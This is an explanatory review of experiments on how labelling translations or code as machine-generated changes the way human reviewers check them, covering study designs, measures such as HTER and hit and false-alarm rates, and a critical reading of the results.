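# How labelling work as machine-generated affects the people who check it

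## What do label experiments test, and how is scrutiny measured?

In a label experiment, researchers show reviewers a piece of work with a statement about who or what produced it, and they vary the statement. This statement, called a provenance label, may be true or false. Researchers have run these experiments on translators and programmers to find out whether people check work differently when they believe a machine produced it.

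One label experiment took place at the University of Bologna, where 47 students on a master's course in translation received the same English version of two Italian course descriptions, one for chemistry and one for pharmacy. Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues (2019), in *Do translator trainees trust machine translation?*, told 24 of the students that a person had translated the text and 23 that a machine had. A machine translation system had produced it, and the researchers had altered it slightly so that half of its 60 sentences were correct and half needed a correction. They told all the students to deliver a text fit for publication and advised them to keep as much of the existing English as they could. Since both groups worked on the same sentences with the same errors, any difference in how they worked could come only from the label or from differences between the students in each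 group.

### Revision, post-editing and code review

The two groups at Bologna believed they were doing different jobs. Translators call it revision when they check and correct a person's translation, and post-editing when they do the same to a machine's. ISO (2017), the international standards body, distinguishes full post-editing, which aims for a text comparable to a human translation, from light post-editing, which aims only for an understandable one. DIN (2026), the German standards body, opened a draft successor to that standard for public comment from September to November 2026. The draft has a broader title, "Post-editing of non-human translation output".

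According to do Carmo and Moorkens (2020), in *Differentiating editing, post-editing, and revision*, revisers mostly read, hoping to approve a good translator's work, and write only when they meet a problem. Post-editors can't assume the translation is finished, and do Carmo and Moorkens argue that their job is a form of translating. They add that translators object when a text sent to them for revision turns out to be machine output. They also cite an estimate that post-editing pays 60 to 65% of the full rate per word. So in translation, the label also signals which job the checker is expected to do. Scansani and colleagues gave both groups the same instructions, but they couldn't equalise the students' prior knowledge of the two jobs, and the students knew revision better.

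In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code, and comments on it, accepts it or rejects it. The change is usually submitted as a pull request, which asks the project to adopt it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers as having incomplete information and limited time, so it helps to know about the author, such as their track record or familiarity with that part of the program. A machine label weakens those cues. In the paper's survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. Because these are self-reports, experiments are needed to test whether reviewers actually behave this way.

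The question now comes up daily because machines draft much of what professionals check. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites industry surveys in which the share of translation businesses using machine translation rose from over 30% in 2023 to above 50% in 2025. The shift has gone further in software. Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The head of the coding tool at Anthropic, an AI company, put the company's figure at "pretty much 100%" by January 2026, in a public post that Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune.

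### What each design can isolate

Ordinary records of work cannot be used to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the work itself. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code, according to a summary by Rahman and colleagues. The reviewers may have been reacting to seeing a machine named as the author, or the code may have needed more rounds.

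The Bologna design removes that ambiguity simply, by putting two labels on identical work. But the text always came from a machine. The researchers first checked it for mistakes typical of machine translation, so that students told it was a human translation would believe it. A label might matter more on a rawer machine text, or on one that a person wrote, but an experiment with one text cannot test that.

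Joke Daems and Lieve Macken, in a 2020 experiment with professional translators, crossed the true source with the stated source. This gives four cells:

- human work with a human label
- human work with a machine label
- machine work with a machine label
- machine work with a human label

Comparing the two labels on the same text shows the effect of the label, while comparing the two texts under the same label shows the effect of real differences between human and machine work. With all four combinations of text and label, researchers can also test whether the label matters more for one kind of text than for the other.

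The difficulty is that two texts never differ only in who wrote them. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?*, where the initials stand for neural machine translation and human translation, went to some trouble over this. From several translation systems they chose the one whose output came closest to the human version in number of errors, and they corrected one small fault to even the count. Each version then had eight errors of the same total severity. Even so, the machine version of the literary text had twice as many errors of accuracy as the human version, and accuracy errors may be easier to spot. (Li and Daems gave their students no label and asked them to guess the source. A guess depends on the text and on the student, so it is weaker evidence than a label that the researchers assign.)

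Other experiments compare reviewers who know that a machine did the work with reviewers who are told nothing. Tang and colleagues did this in 2024 with 28 students who had to check and repair code that a language model had written. Of all the designs, this comes closest to the practical question of disclosure, which means telling reviewers truthfully that a machine produced or helped to produce the work. But telling reviewers nothing is different from telling them that a person wrote the code. They may assume that a colleague wrote it, or they may suspect a machine. That suspicion presumably becomes more common as machine drafting spreads, so the mixture of beliefs in the comparison group probably changes from year to year.

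Experiments can also label human work as machine-generated. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files. They based the files on versions of two open-source projects from before October 2021, to be sure that people had written the code. They attributed certain sections to CodeForgeAI, a tool they had invented so that no participant would already dislike it. Each section was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others. Because all the code was human-written, differences in quality between human and machine code cannot explain the results, but the experiment also cannot show whether the label helps reviewers catch the faults that machines typically make.

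Khojah and colleagues' label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the labelled code was highlighted on the screen. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some as a requirement to check the code against. The experiment therefore compared code that had a label, a prompt and a highlight with code that had none of these, so any difference may not be due to the label alone.

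A design that uses a false label also depends on reviewers believing it. Participants who don't believe the label are, in practice, in the wrong group, and enough of them will make a real effect look smaller than it is.

### Effort, edits, errors found and ratings

The claim that a label made people check more carefully could refer to several outcomes, and a label can change one without changing the others.

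Scrutiny is the effort a reviewer puts in, and the obvious measure of it is time. Scansani and colleagues express this as words per second, so a student who spends 40 seconds on a 20-word sentence scores 0.5. Eye tracking gives more detail. Khojah and colleagues count a fixation when the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and they add up the fixations on a stretch of code to get the time the reviewer spent on it. They also measure saccades, the jumps between fixations. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming, so a reviewer may well spend longer on a passage without reading it more closely.

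None of this shows whether the reviewer found any faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files to make the task realistic, but they told participants that nobody would assess their performance, and they did not score whether participants found the faults. They cite an eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which programmers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. That is some reason to treat gaze as a sign of effective checking, though the correlation may run the other way, since a programmer who notices something odd will keep looking at it. If a label makes reviewers look longer, they may not find more bugs as a result.

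Edits are the changes that a reviewer makes. Errors found are harder to count, because the researchers have to know where the errors are. Either they plant the errors themselves (seeded errors) or expert judges mark the work beforehand. The researchers then need to count separately any changes or comments that don't match an error. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change-decomposition on code review*, tested whether reviewers do better when a large change is split into logical parts. They separately recorded defects found, wrongly reported issues, suggested improvements and time. Their experiment didn't use labels, but these separate measures are a good model for one that does.

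Ratings record reviewers' opinions of how good the work is, how far they trust it, and how competent its author is. A reviewer can rate a text lower because of its label but check it just as carefully as they would have without the label. When researchers know whether a code change is correct, a decision to accept or reject it shows whether the reviewer caught any error. Otherwise, the acceptance rate is closer to a rating.

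The number of edits and the number of errors found are the easiest measures to confuse, and examples from the Bologna experiment show how they can differ. One phrase in the text, about drugs during pregnancy, in children and in the elderly, was already correct. The same number of students in each group left it alone. Among those who changed it, students with the human label mostly altered a preposition, while students with the machine label also replaced terms, so they made more edits without correcting any errors. Another example, a heading about chemical reactions, had a wrong term and missing plurals. There, 58.3% of students with the human label found both problems, compared with 34.8% of those with the machine label, and the group that edited more also found more errors. Scansani and colleagues chose these examples because they showed the largest gaps between the groups, so they are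 no guide to the average difference.

### Putting numbers on edits and corrections

The standard measure of editing in translation is HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate). It is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the edited version, usually given as a percentage. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a run of words of any length. If a reviewer replaces one word, deletes another and moves a phrase, and the finished sentence has 20 words, the HTER is 3/20, or 15%. HTER doesn't measure whether edits are needed or correct, so the score would still be 15% if all three edits were matters of taste or all three introduced mistakes.

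In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) devised HTER to grade translation systems, and they took the length from independent reference translations. To limit the effect of editors' habits, they coached their annotators to change as little as possible, and they noted that scores are much higher when annotators have no reason to limit their edits. In a label experiment, everyone edits the same text, so a difference in HTER between the groups reflects the editors. It shows only how much they changed the text, because HTER counts the smallest number of edits that leads from the first version to the last. It doesn't capture an hour of fruitless searching, or a change that the reviewer makes and then undoes.

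To measure whether the changes did any good, Li and Daems use a formula from Daems and Macken's experiment:

Revision quality = (weighted necessary changes − weighted over-revisions) / weighted total of errors

A necessary change corrects a real error, while an over-revision introduces an error into a correct passage. Errors are weighted by severity, with 2 for a critical error and 1 for a minor one. The translations that Li and Daems used had eight errors with a total weight of 14, which implies six critical and two minor errors. Suppose a student corrects three critical errors, for a weight of 6, and introduces one into a correct sentence, for a weight of 2. The score is (6 − 2)/14 = 0.29. A reviewer who corrects every error and adds none scores 1, and a reviewer whose new errors outweigh their corrections scores below zero. The lowest score in the study was −0.14.

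The formula has limitations too. A student who corrects two critical errors and damages nothing gets the same score as the first student, 4/14 or 0.29, despite finding fewer errors. The formula also excludes unnecessary but harmless changes, which Li and Daems call hyperrevisions. A reviewer could reword every sound sentence into an equally sound one, producing a very high HTER, without changing the revision-quality score.

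### Hits and false alarms

The benefit and harm of scrutiny can be measured separately with two counts from signal detection theory, which studies decisions under uncertainty. A hit is a real error that the reviewer flags or corrects. A false alarm is sound work that the reviewer flags or changes as if it were wrong. The table gives invented counts for a reviewer who checks 100 passages, of which 20 contain an error and 80 are sound.

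| Label | Hits (of 20 errors) | False alarms (of 80 sound passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 (50%) | 8 (10%) |
| Machine | 14 (70%) | 18 (22.5%) |

With the machine label, the reviewer caught 14 errors instead of 10, but also flagged ten more passages that had nothing wrong with them. Counting only the errors found would make the label look helpful.

Hits can rise because a reviewer's sensitivity improves or because the reviewer's threshold falls. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells errors from sound work, and the threshold is how much evidence of error the reviewer wants before acting. Better sensitivity can increase hits without increasing false alarms, whereas a lower threshold increases both, as in the table. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, converts the hit and false-alarm rates to positions on the bell curve and takes the distance between them. It is 1.28 in both rows,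 so the label lowered this reviewer's threshold without improving sensitivity.

An experiment can draw this distinction only if it includes both sound and faulty work. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) included both in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Their 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed code revision, which carried a human or an AI label and was either correct or incorrect. They call accepting an incorrect revision (a missed error) over-compliance, and rejecting a correct one (a false alarm) under-compliance.

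## Do translators correct a text differently when told that a machine translated it?

Translation researchers have not found a consistent effect of the label. The trainees at Bologna edited about as much when they believed a machine had translated the text as when they believed a person had. The professionals in Daems and Macken's experiment improved machine translation most when they thought a person had produced it. In both experiments, the researchers changed the name of the job along with the stated source, which makes either result harder to interpret.

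### What the Bologna trainees did

Scansani and colleagues analysed edits and speed with separate mixed models. These models account for differences between students, some of whom edit more than others throughout a text, and between sentences, some of which everyone edits more.

| Sentences | Label | HTER | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Human | 7.3% | 0.492 |
| Correct | Machine | 9.0% | 0.598 |
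| Faulty | Human | 25.4% | 0.470 |
| Faulty | Machine | 23.6% | 0.399 |

The students edited faulty sentences far more than correct ones (p < 0.0001), so they were evidently reading and judging the text. The label had no significant effect on HTER (p = 0.6), meaning that differences at least this large would appear in about 60% of such experiments even if the label did nothing. The differences were also small, at about a third of one edit in a 20-word sentence.

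Students edited correct sentences slightly more and faulty sentences slightly less with the machine label than with the human label. The difference in HTER between faulty and correct sentences was 18.1 points with the human label and 14.6 with the machine label. If this effect were real, it would suggest that the machine label made students a little worse at putting their edits where the text needed them. But the p-value for this interaction, which tests whether the effect of the label depends on the correctness of the sentence, was 0.14, so it may well be chance.

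The label also had no significant effect on speed (p = 0.44, and 0.43 for the interaction). The machine-label group took an estimated 33 seconds or so on a correct 20-word sentence, and the other group took about 41. On a faulty sentence of the same length, the machine-label group took about 50 seconds and the other group about 43. (The paper's text gives the gap on faulty sentences as 0.010 words per second, but the model estimates imply 0.071.) Scansani and colleagues suggest that post-editors confirm good sentences quickly because productivity matters so much in post-editing, but take longer over bad ones because they have had less practice at fixing them. That's plausible, but the speed data are too noisy to support it. They don't even show a significant difference between correct and faulty sentences (p = 0.12), although the faulty ones plainly needed more work.

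The faults in the text were mild. Three evaluators judged each sentence, and by majority vote none failed to convey the meaning of the Italian. The experiment therefore can't show whether a machine label helps people catch a serious mistranslation, probably the error a client would most want caught. English was also a second language for most of the students, and they hadn't studied the subjects of the text, which may have made them reluctant to change a term they weren't sure of.

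In a questionnaire before the task, all the students called machine translation useful or very useful to translators. Opinion in the industry was more divided. In a 2019 survey that Scansani and colleagues cite, 30% of respondents saw machine translation as a positive trend and 20% as a negative one. If a machine label works by making people distrust the text, it may have had little effect on these students. The researchers had also told them a week earlier that the study compared post-editing with revision.

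### Single sentences with large gaps

Scansani and colleagues found no overall effect, then went back to the sentences on which the two groups' average HTER differed most. One was the heading about chemical reactions mentioned earlier, where 14 of 24 "revisers" but only 8 of 23 "post-editors" fixed both the term and the plurals. In the paper's post-edited example, the student replaced the term but left the singulars. Scansani and colleagues write that the revisers seem to have paid more attention to sentences like this.

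If three revisers had missed a fault and three more post-editors had found both, the gap would have disappeared. A two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.15 for this sentence alone. But the researchers picked the sentence from 30 faulty ones because its HTER gap was large, and among 30 sentences chance alone would probably produce several gaps of this size in one direction or the other.

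Another of the paper's examples is even less secure. The sentence "The requirement to take the test is to have taken the Microbiology" only needed the word "examination" at the end. According to the paper, 54% of revisers made other changes across the sentence, against 4.8% of post-editors. The 4.8% figure is almost certainly a misprint. Adding one word to make a 13-word sentence gives an HTER of 1/13, or 7.7%, but the post-editors' average for this sentence was 43.8%. The average could not be that high if nearly all of them had only added one word. A figure of 47.8% (11 of 23) would fit, and would leave hardly any difference between the groups.

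Post-editors changed the correct sentences in this selection more than revisers did. Most revisers left alone a sentence about technical solutions for reducing the use of solvents, while most post-editors changed a verb tense or turned verbs into nouns. The sentence's average HTER was 6.8% for revisers and 11.4% for post-editors. Scansani and colleagues regard such preferential changes as a better sign of distrust than time spent looking up terms, since anyone without a chemistry degree would have to look those up. They didn't classify the edits in the rest of the text, so it's unclear whether the machine label led to more preferential changes overall.

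### What a null result from 47 students is worth

Scansani and colleagues accurately report that they found no evidence of a lack of trust in machine translation. They also suggest that newly trained translators are less prejudiced against post-editing than one might expect. The experiment can't establish this, because the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Each student saw only one label, so the comparison depends mainly on how many students took part. Testing each student on 60 sentences measures that student more precisely but doesn't add students. With groups of 23 and 24, the chance of a significant result reaches 80% only if the true difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, where the standard deviation describes how much students with the same label differ from one another. A difference that big means the average student with one label would edit more than about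 79% of students with the other label do. For a single fault, it would be roughly equivalent to half of one group finding it and 86% of the other.

Most researchers would still care about a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, but an experiment of this size would miss a true difference that large about 60% of the time. The Bologna result is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect on trainees like these, but weak evidence that there is no effect.

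### Professionals with the wrong label

*Post-editing human translations and revising machine translations* (Daems and Macken, 2020) is more informative because it varied the text's true source and its stated source independently. Sánchez Ramos (2022), in *Maarit Koponen et al. (eds). Translation Revision and Post-editing*, describes the participants as professional translation agencies working between English and Dutch. They learned the text's supposed source from the request, which was either to revise a human translation or to post-edit a machine translation.

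The texts came from the Dutch Parallel Corpus, a collection of texts paired with their translations. According to Bayón Cenitagoya (2023), in *Review of the book Translation, Revision, and Postediting*, Daems and Macken produced the machine versions with DeepL and Google Translate, then classified the problems in every translation by severity. The machine versions had more errors than the human ones, and their errors were more serious. Only the machine versions had grammatical errors.

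Sánchez Castany reports in *Book review* that translators made significantly more changes to machine translation when they thought they were revising a person's work than when they thought they were post-editing. Many of these changes were preferential, but the quality of the work was also higher. With human translation, the translators who thought they were post-editing did better than those who thought they were revising. So translators given the false label did better work with both kinds of text. Li and Daems, one of whom ran the experiment, report that machine translation presented as human received the most changes and improved the most.

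The most relevant comparison for disclosure is between machine translations that were correctly labelled as machine-translated and those that were mislabelled. Translators made fewer changes to the correctly labelled texts and improved them less. One would expect the opposite if knowing about the machine made translators more wary.

It is unclear how much confidence these results deserve. The published summaries of the experiment give the direction of the differences in quality but not their size, and they report statistical significance only for the number of changes. They also conflict on whether the experiment supported its hypothesis. Bayón Cenitagoya writes that the chapter proved the hypothesis that translators feel freer to make changes when they think they are post-editing machine output than when they think they are revising a colleague's work. But if machine translation received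 more changes when presented as revision than as post-editing, the hypothesis was wrong for that kind of text.

Daems and Macken's quality scores are hard to compare between human and machine translations, because the formula divides by the total weight of the errors in the translation before revision. Robert, Schrijver and Ureel (2022), in *Measuring translation revision competence and post-editing competence in translation trainees*, give the weights as 3 for a critical problem with a major effect on accuracy or intelligibility, 2 for a shift in meaning, 1 for a small error that readers can see past, and 0 for a difference that isn't really an error. If the human version of a text has errors worth 5 points and the machine version has errors worth 20, a translator who introduces one new minor error loses 0.20 on the human text but only 0.05 on the machine text. It would therefore be a mistake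 to read much into the finding that revised machine translations scored highest of all and revised human translations lowest. Comparing the two labels on the same text avoids this problem, because the denominator is the same.

A different scoring formula might give a different ranking. Robert, Schrijver and Ureel compared seven ways of scoring this kind of work, using 11 students who each revised one text and post-edited another. Some methods counted only necessary changes, some subtracted new errors, and some gave credit for spotting an error without fixing it. The seven methods gave significantly different scores for revision, but only some of the time for post-editing. A translator who makes many changes, as Daems and Macken's revisers of machine translation did, has more chances both to correct errors and to introduce them, so it matters whether the formula counts both.

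### The same label on everything

Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, used a false label for a different purpose, to keep translators' opinions of machines from affecting a comparison of human and machine translation. They expected that translators who knew both kinds were present would spend their time guessing which was which, and might judge the translations they took for machine output more harshly.

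Fischer and Läubli studied ten in-house translators at a multinational insurance company, two working from German into English, four into French and four into Italian. Outside translators whom the company regularly hired had translated each document, and so had a translation system trained partly on the company's own material. The researchers gave each participant 150 consecutive segments (sentences or paragraphs), about half from each source in a random mixture, and said that a machine had translated all of them. Participants had 90 minutes to correct spelling and grammar but not style, and to flag wrong terms, omissions and typographical errors. Three ran out of time.

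| Into | Human segments edited | Machine segments edited | HTER, human | HTER, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 of 150 (13.3%) | 37 of 150 (24.7%) | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| French | 67 of 237 (28.3%) | 90 of 238 (37.8%) | 7.4% | 8.0% |
| Italian | 65 of 244 (26.6%) | 50 of 248 (20.2%) | 3.7% | 3.8% |

The English and French translators edited significantly more of the machine segments than of the human ones. The Italian translators edited more of the human segments, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.11). Each language had two to four translators, so the difference between languages could come from the documents, the systems or a few people's habits.

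The translators flagged wrong terminology more often in machine segments than in human ones: 15 against 8 in English, 39 against 27 in French, and 19 against 18 in Italian. They flagged omissions more often in machine segments in English (5 against 1), but more often in human segments in French (14 against 12) and Italian (4 against 1). Typographical errors were rare in both. None of the differences in flagged errors was significant.

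These comparisons all group segments by whether a human or a machine actually translated them. Every segment had the same label, so the label cannot by itself explain why translators edited more machine segments than human ones in English and French. It also means the experiment cannot show what effect the label had. Across the three languages, the translators edited 152 of 631 human segments, or 24%, and they might have edited fewer or more if they had known that a colleague wrote them. Fischer and Läubli would have needed a second group with a human label to find out, and they suggest a test along those lines.

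Giving every text the same label is a sensible way to compare translations, but the comparison is fair only if the label affects work on human and machine translation equally. It did not in Daems and Macken's experiment, where the machine label was associated with better work on human translation and worse work on machine translation. If insurance translators respond the same way, Fischer and Läubli's label may have made the two sources look more alike than a human label would have.

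The translators seem to have believed what they were told. None of their comments suggested that they had noticed the mixture, and one complained, in German, that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment that a person had translated. But the mixture made the terminology inconsistent. The German word for a sole proprietorship, *Einzelfirma*, was *entreprise individuelle* in the machine version and *raison individuelle* in the human one. After three machine segments with the first term, a translator flagged a human segment with the second as inconsistent. The flag was right, because the company's terminology list used the machine's term. Where the list had no entry, translators would probably have flagged whichever version came second.

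Fischer and Läubli had no independent list of the errors in the text, so the flags record what the translators thought was wrong. An unflagged segment may have been sound, or the translator may have missed an error. People may also notice errors from one source more easily than errors from the other. In *Beyond Human-Only (2024)*, a study of combining people and machines to produce high-quality translations, human post-editors made fewer changes to human translations than to machine ones. The paper suggests that editors overlook some errors in human text because its patterns are familiar, while the less familiar patterns of machine text make errors stand out. If so, part of the difference between human and machine segments in Fischer and Läubli's figures could reflect how visible the errors were rather than the effect of any label.

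### A label or a job?

The name of the job changed along with the label at Bologna and in Daems and Macken's experiment, so either the name or the label could have affected how people worked.

Translators treat revision and post-editing as separate jobs. Li and Daems cite a 2022 survey by Girletti in which corporate translators in Switzerland said so, although they read in similar ways for both. Li and Daems also describe a literary project in which one person post-edited a machine translation and another then revised it. The post-editor mostly corrected machine errors, and the reviser mostly made preferential changes to style and coherence. This difference isn't all a matter of habit, because many of the machine errors were gone by the time the reviser saw the text. Training may reinforce the separation. *Comparing L2 translation, translation revision, and post-editing competences in translation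 trainees* (Robert, Schrijver and Ureel, 2023) summarises pilot studies in which students trained in revision looked things up more often than students without that training, and did more searches to justify their changes.

Habits of this kind, or money, could explain why Daems and Macken's translators made more changes to machine translation when revising it than when post-editing it. Bayón Cenitagoya reports that prices in the experiment were generally higher for revision than for post-editing, and an agency that charges more for a job can spend longer on it. On this account, translators work harder on revision because it pays better and more is expected of them, and the belief that a machine wrote the text has no effect of its own. But this doesn't explain the results for human translation, where the translators who thought they were post-editing, the cheaper job, did better work.

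The label might also tell translators which errors to look for. According to Robert, Schrijver and Ureel, Konttinen and colleagues list knowledge of typical human errors as specific to revision and knowledge of typical machine errors as specific to post-editing. If translators relied heavily on such knowledge, those given the true label should have done best, but in Daems and Macken's experiment they did worst. Surprise fits the results on machine translation better. A reviser who expects a colleague's competent work but finds a grammar mistake that no colleague would make may stop trusting the text and check all of it. It's less clear why a post-editor would do better with an unexpectedly good text.

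Some evidence suggests that whether translators are revising or post-editing affects what they do about a problem more than whether they notice it. Robert, Schrijver and Ureel had 11 trainees revise a human translation and post-edit a machine translation, both from Dutch into French. The trainees did better overall at revision, but their ability to detect problems did not differ significantly between the tasks. With so small a group, this is weak evidence of no difference. And because one translation really was human and the other really was machine-made, the better performance at revision may have come from the text rather than the task.

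The null result at Bologna is also harder to interpret because the machine label implied a different job, post-editing. Distrust of machines may make students edit more, while the habits of post-editing, in which speed counts and a usable sentence is good enough, may make them edit less. These effects could cancel out and leave the average HTER unchanged. The shared instructions advised against over-editing, but translators don't always follow such advice. Sánchez Ramos reports that Nitzke and Gros analysed keystroke records from three English–German studies and found that translators over-edit even when they have clear guidelines.

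Researchers could separate the effect of the stated source from the effect of the job's name. They could give every participant the same neutral job, such as checking a translation and making it fit for publication, at the same rate of pay, and change only a line that states where the translation came from. They could then give two more groups the same machine translation with the same stated source, but call the job revision in one group and post-editing in the other. If only the name of the job made a difference, the results from translation would have little bearing on programmers, whose job is called code review whoever wrote the code.

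The experiments are also becoming dated. All three used translation systems from 2020 or earlier, before large language models came into general use for translation. In 2025, Li and Daems could still cite only a few experiments comparing revision with post-editing, all between European languages. Machine output was already becoming more fluent when the three experiments took place, and Nitzke and colleagues had warned in 2019 that this made its errors harder to spot. Daems and Macken's revisers may have corrected machine translation so thoroughly because its grammar mistakes alarmed them. If so, a more fluent machine text would alarm revisers less, and a false human label might no longer produce the better result.

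## What happens when nobody says who did the translation?

Translators who aren't told where a text came from still form an opinion about its source, so a group given no label will hold a mix of right and wrong beliefs. Li and Daems studied such a group, comparing what their students guessed about the source with how well they corrected the texts.

The 16 students were on a master's course at Hunan University, and all were native Chinese speakers working into English. The news text came from a Chinese government paper on the Belt and Road Initiative, and the literary text came from an essay on time by Liang Shiqiu. Each was only four sentences long. An undergraduate studying English wrote the human translations without using machine translation or looking anything up online, and DeepL produced the machine translations. Eight students received the human translation of the literary text and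 the machine translation of the news text, and the other eight received the reverse. All of them had guidelines for both revision and post-editing, and there was no time limit.

Asking for a guess also told the students that a machine might be involved. They were probably more alert to the possibility than a translator who opens an unlabelled file at work.

### What the students guessed, and why

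The students guessed right 25 times out of 32, or 78%. Random guessing would do that well about once in a thousand tries. But there were only four translations, so the figure depends heavily on how typical those four were.

Most students judged the source by how freely the text was translated. Seven of the eight who had the machine news text called it too literal and correctly attributed it to a machine. Six students recognised the machine literary text from phrases such as "the second hand on the clock move one by one". All eight who had the human literary text identified it correctly, pointing to omissions and to links the translator had added, such as "after all, time is life". Of those who had the human news text, four thought a person had translated it, because the translator had dropped a redundant phrase and divided a long sentence. The other four found it awkward and word-for-word,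 and took it for machine output.

Errors were a less reliable cue. The machine-translated news text had "the Belt and Road" instead of "the Belt and Road Initiative". Four students cited this as evidence of a machine, but another reasoned that machines usually get terminology right, so a person must have made the mistake. The human-translated literary text contained the misspelling "calender", which a machine would rarely produce, but only one student noticed it.

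### Did belief affect the corrections?

The table gives Li and Daems's revision-quality scores, which have a maximum of 1, with the number of students in brackets.

| Text | True source | Guessed right | All students | Took it for human | Took it for machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Machine | 7 of 8 | 0.21 | 0.29 (1) | 0.20 (7) |
| News | Human | 4 of 8 | 0.12 | 0.20 (4) | 0.04 (4) |
| Literary | Machine | 6 of 8 | 0.30 | 0.29 (2) | 0.30 (6) |
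| Literary | Human | 8 of 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 (8) | none |

The largest difference is between the two literary versions. Students removed a net total of about 30% of the weighted errors from the machine version, but in the human version they added almost as much error as they removed. This difference was significant (p = 0.001), while the one for the news text wasn't (p = 0.26). The extra accuracy errors in the literary machine version could account for the difference, so it doesn't by itself show whether students' beliefs about who did the translation affected their work.

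The way Li and Daems divided the students could also have contributed. If the eight who had the machine literary text and the human news text were better at correcting, the gap between machine and human would be wider on the literary text and narrower on the news text, which is the pattern in the table. The two groups had almost identical scores for English proficiency, but proficiency isn't the same as skill in revision.

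Li and Daems conclude that students corrected best when they believed a person had translated the news text and a machine had translated the literary one. They suggest that students distrust human translators' subjectivity in news and machines' ability to handle literature, and that this distrust makes them check more critically. They also offer an almost opposite explanation, that students had clearer expectations of these texts, felt more confident, and so put in more effort. They didn't measure trust, confidence or effort in a way that could decide between the two explanations.

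The scores give this conclusion little support. For the literary text, it rests on a difference of 0.01. If either of the two students who took the machine version for human work had fixed one more minor error, the pair's average would have risen to about 0.32 and the order would have reversed. For the machine news text, the 0.29 is one student's score. The best score on that text, 0.64, came from a student who had recognised it as machine translation.

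Only the human news text allows a comparison between groups of equal size, with four students in each. The difference of 0.16 equals slightly more than one critical error per student. Li and Daems compared only the averages, but a t-test reconstructed from their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is suggestive at most. The result also fits badly with the idea that distrust leads to better checking, because the students who called this text awkward and unnatural corrected it worst.

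Differences in skill could explain it better. A student who can see that an omission was deliberate may also be better at seeing which other phrases are wrong. Such a student would be more likely to recognise that a human translated the text and to correct it well, even if the belief had no effect. In Daems and Macken's experiment, by contrast, the researchers decided what each translator would believe, so skill could not determine the belief.

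### How well do professionals recognise machine text?

Professional translators aren't necessarily better at this than students. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, brought 69 of them together in Milan in December 2024 and gave each three short stories in Italian. ChatGPT-4o had written two, and the third was a 1954 story by Alberto Moravia. None of the stories was a translation, so the translators couldn't look for traces of a source text. Farrell told them that anywhere from none to all three might be machine-generated. They scored each story from 0 (human) to 10 (machine).

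Of the 68 translators with complete scores, 11 (16.2%) clearly separated Moravia's story from the other two and identified it as the human one. Farrell puts the chance of guessing the right combination at 1 in 12, so 11 or more successes would be unlikely by luck alone (about 2.5%), and concludes that these translators used analytical skill. Farrell notes that this probability rises to about 13% if participants assumed that at least one story was human. But another nine translators separated the stories just as clearly and got them exactly the wrong way round. Of the 20 who saw a marked difference, then, 11 correctly identified which side was human, about as many as coin-tossing would produce.

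If scores of 0 to 3 count as "human" and 7 to 10 as "machine", the translators gave 86 right verdicts and 81 wrong ones across the three stories. They were often confident, but they drew opposite conclusions from the same features. Some read Moravia's rare words as a sign of human creativity, and others thought a machine had made them up. Only two translators noticed a real giveaway in one of the ChatGPT stories, where a character knocks at a door and is then heard ringing the bell.

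More recent systems also produce translations that are hard to recognise as machine-made, at least in English. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers to compare published translations of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine versions of the same passages. Two AI agents drafted, reviewed and revised the machine versions. Each reader compared both versions of two excerpts, each about 30 pages long. After reading a single version, readers took 14 of 30 machine translations for human and 12 of 30 human translations for machine. After reading both, they identified the machine version in 17 of 30 cases. Even when readers were highly confident, 8 of their 20 guesses were wrong.

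These readers did not have the original, and a translator checking a text against its source has more information to judge by. The result may also be specific to English. In a small follow-up with translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, four of five native speakers identified the machine version, and one Polish reader was certain after about a tenth of the text.

Programmers also have trouble recognising generated code, so poor recognition affects any experiment that compares a machine label with no label. Suppose that people find 10 percentage points more of the errors when they believe a machine produced the work, and that half of the unlabelled group already suspects one did. Even if everyone in the labelled group believes the label, the experiment will show a difference of only 5 points.

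### When quality drives the guess

Reviewers who can't recognise a translation's source may guess it from how good the text seems. In *Man vs. machine* (2025), Alkhofi had 22 university instructors in Saudi Arabia rate English-to-Arabic translations of 22 short extracts. They saw two unlabelled versions of each extract, one by a student nearing the end of a translation degree and one by Google Translate. On a scale from 1 to 5, Google's versions averaged 3.73 and the students' 2.77. Yet the instructors gave significantly higher ratings to translations they believed were by students, and they often attributed the better version to a student and the worse one to Google.

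Alkhofi interprets this as a strong bias against machine translation. The instructors certainly seem to have expected machine translation to be worse. But this expectation may not have lowered their ratings, because the form asked which version seemed machine-generated only after asking for both ratings. An instructor could have judged the two versions on their merits and then assumed that the one they rated lower came from Google. Some may instead have become suspicious while reading and marked the text down for it, but we can't tell from the ratings which happened. Either way, an instructor who assumes that the worse version is the machine's will usually be wrong when the machine's translation is better.

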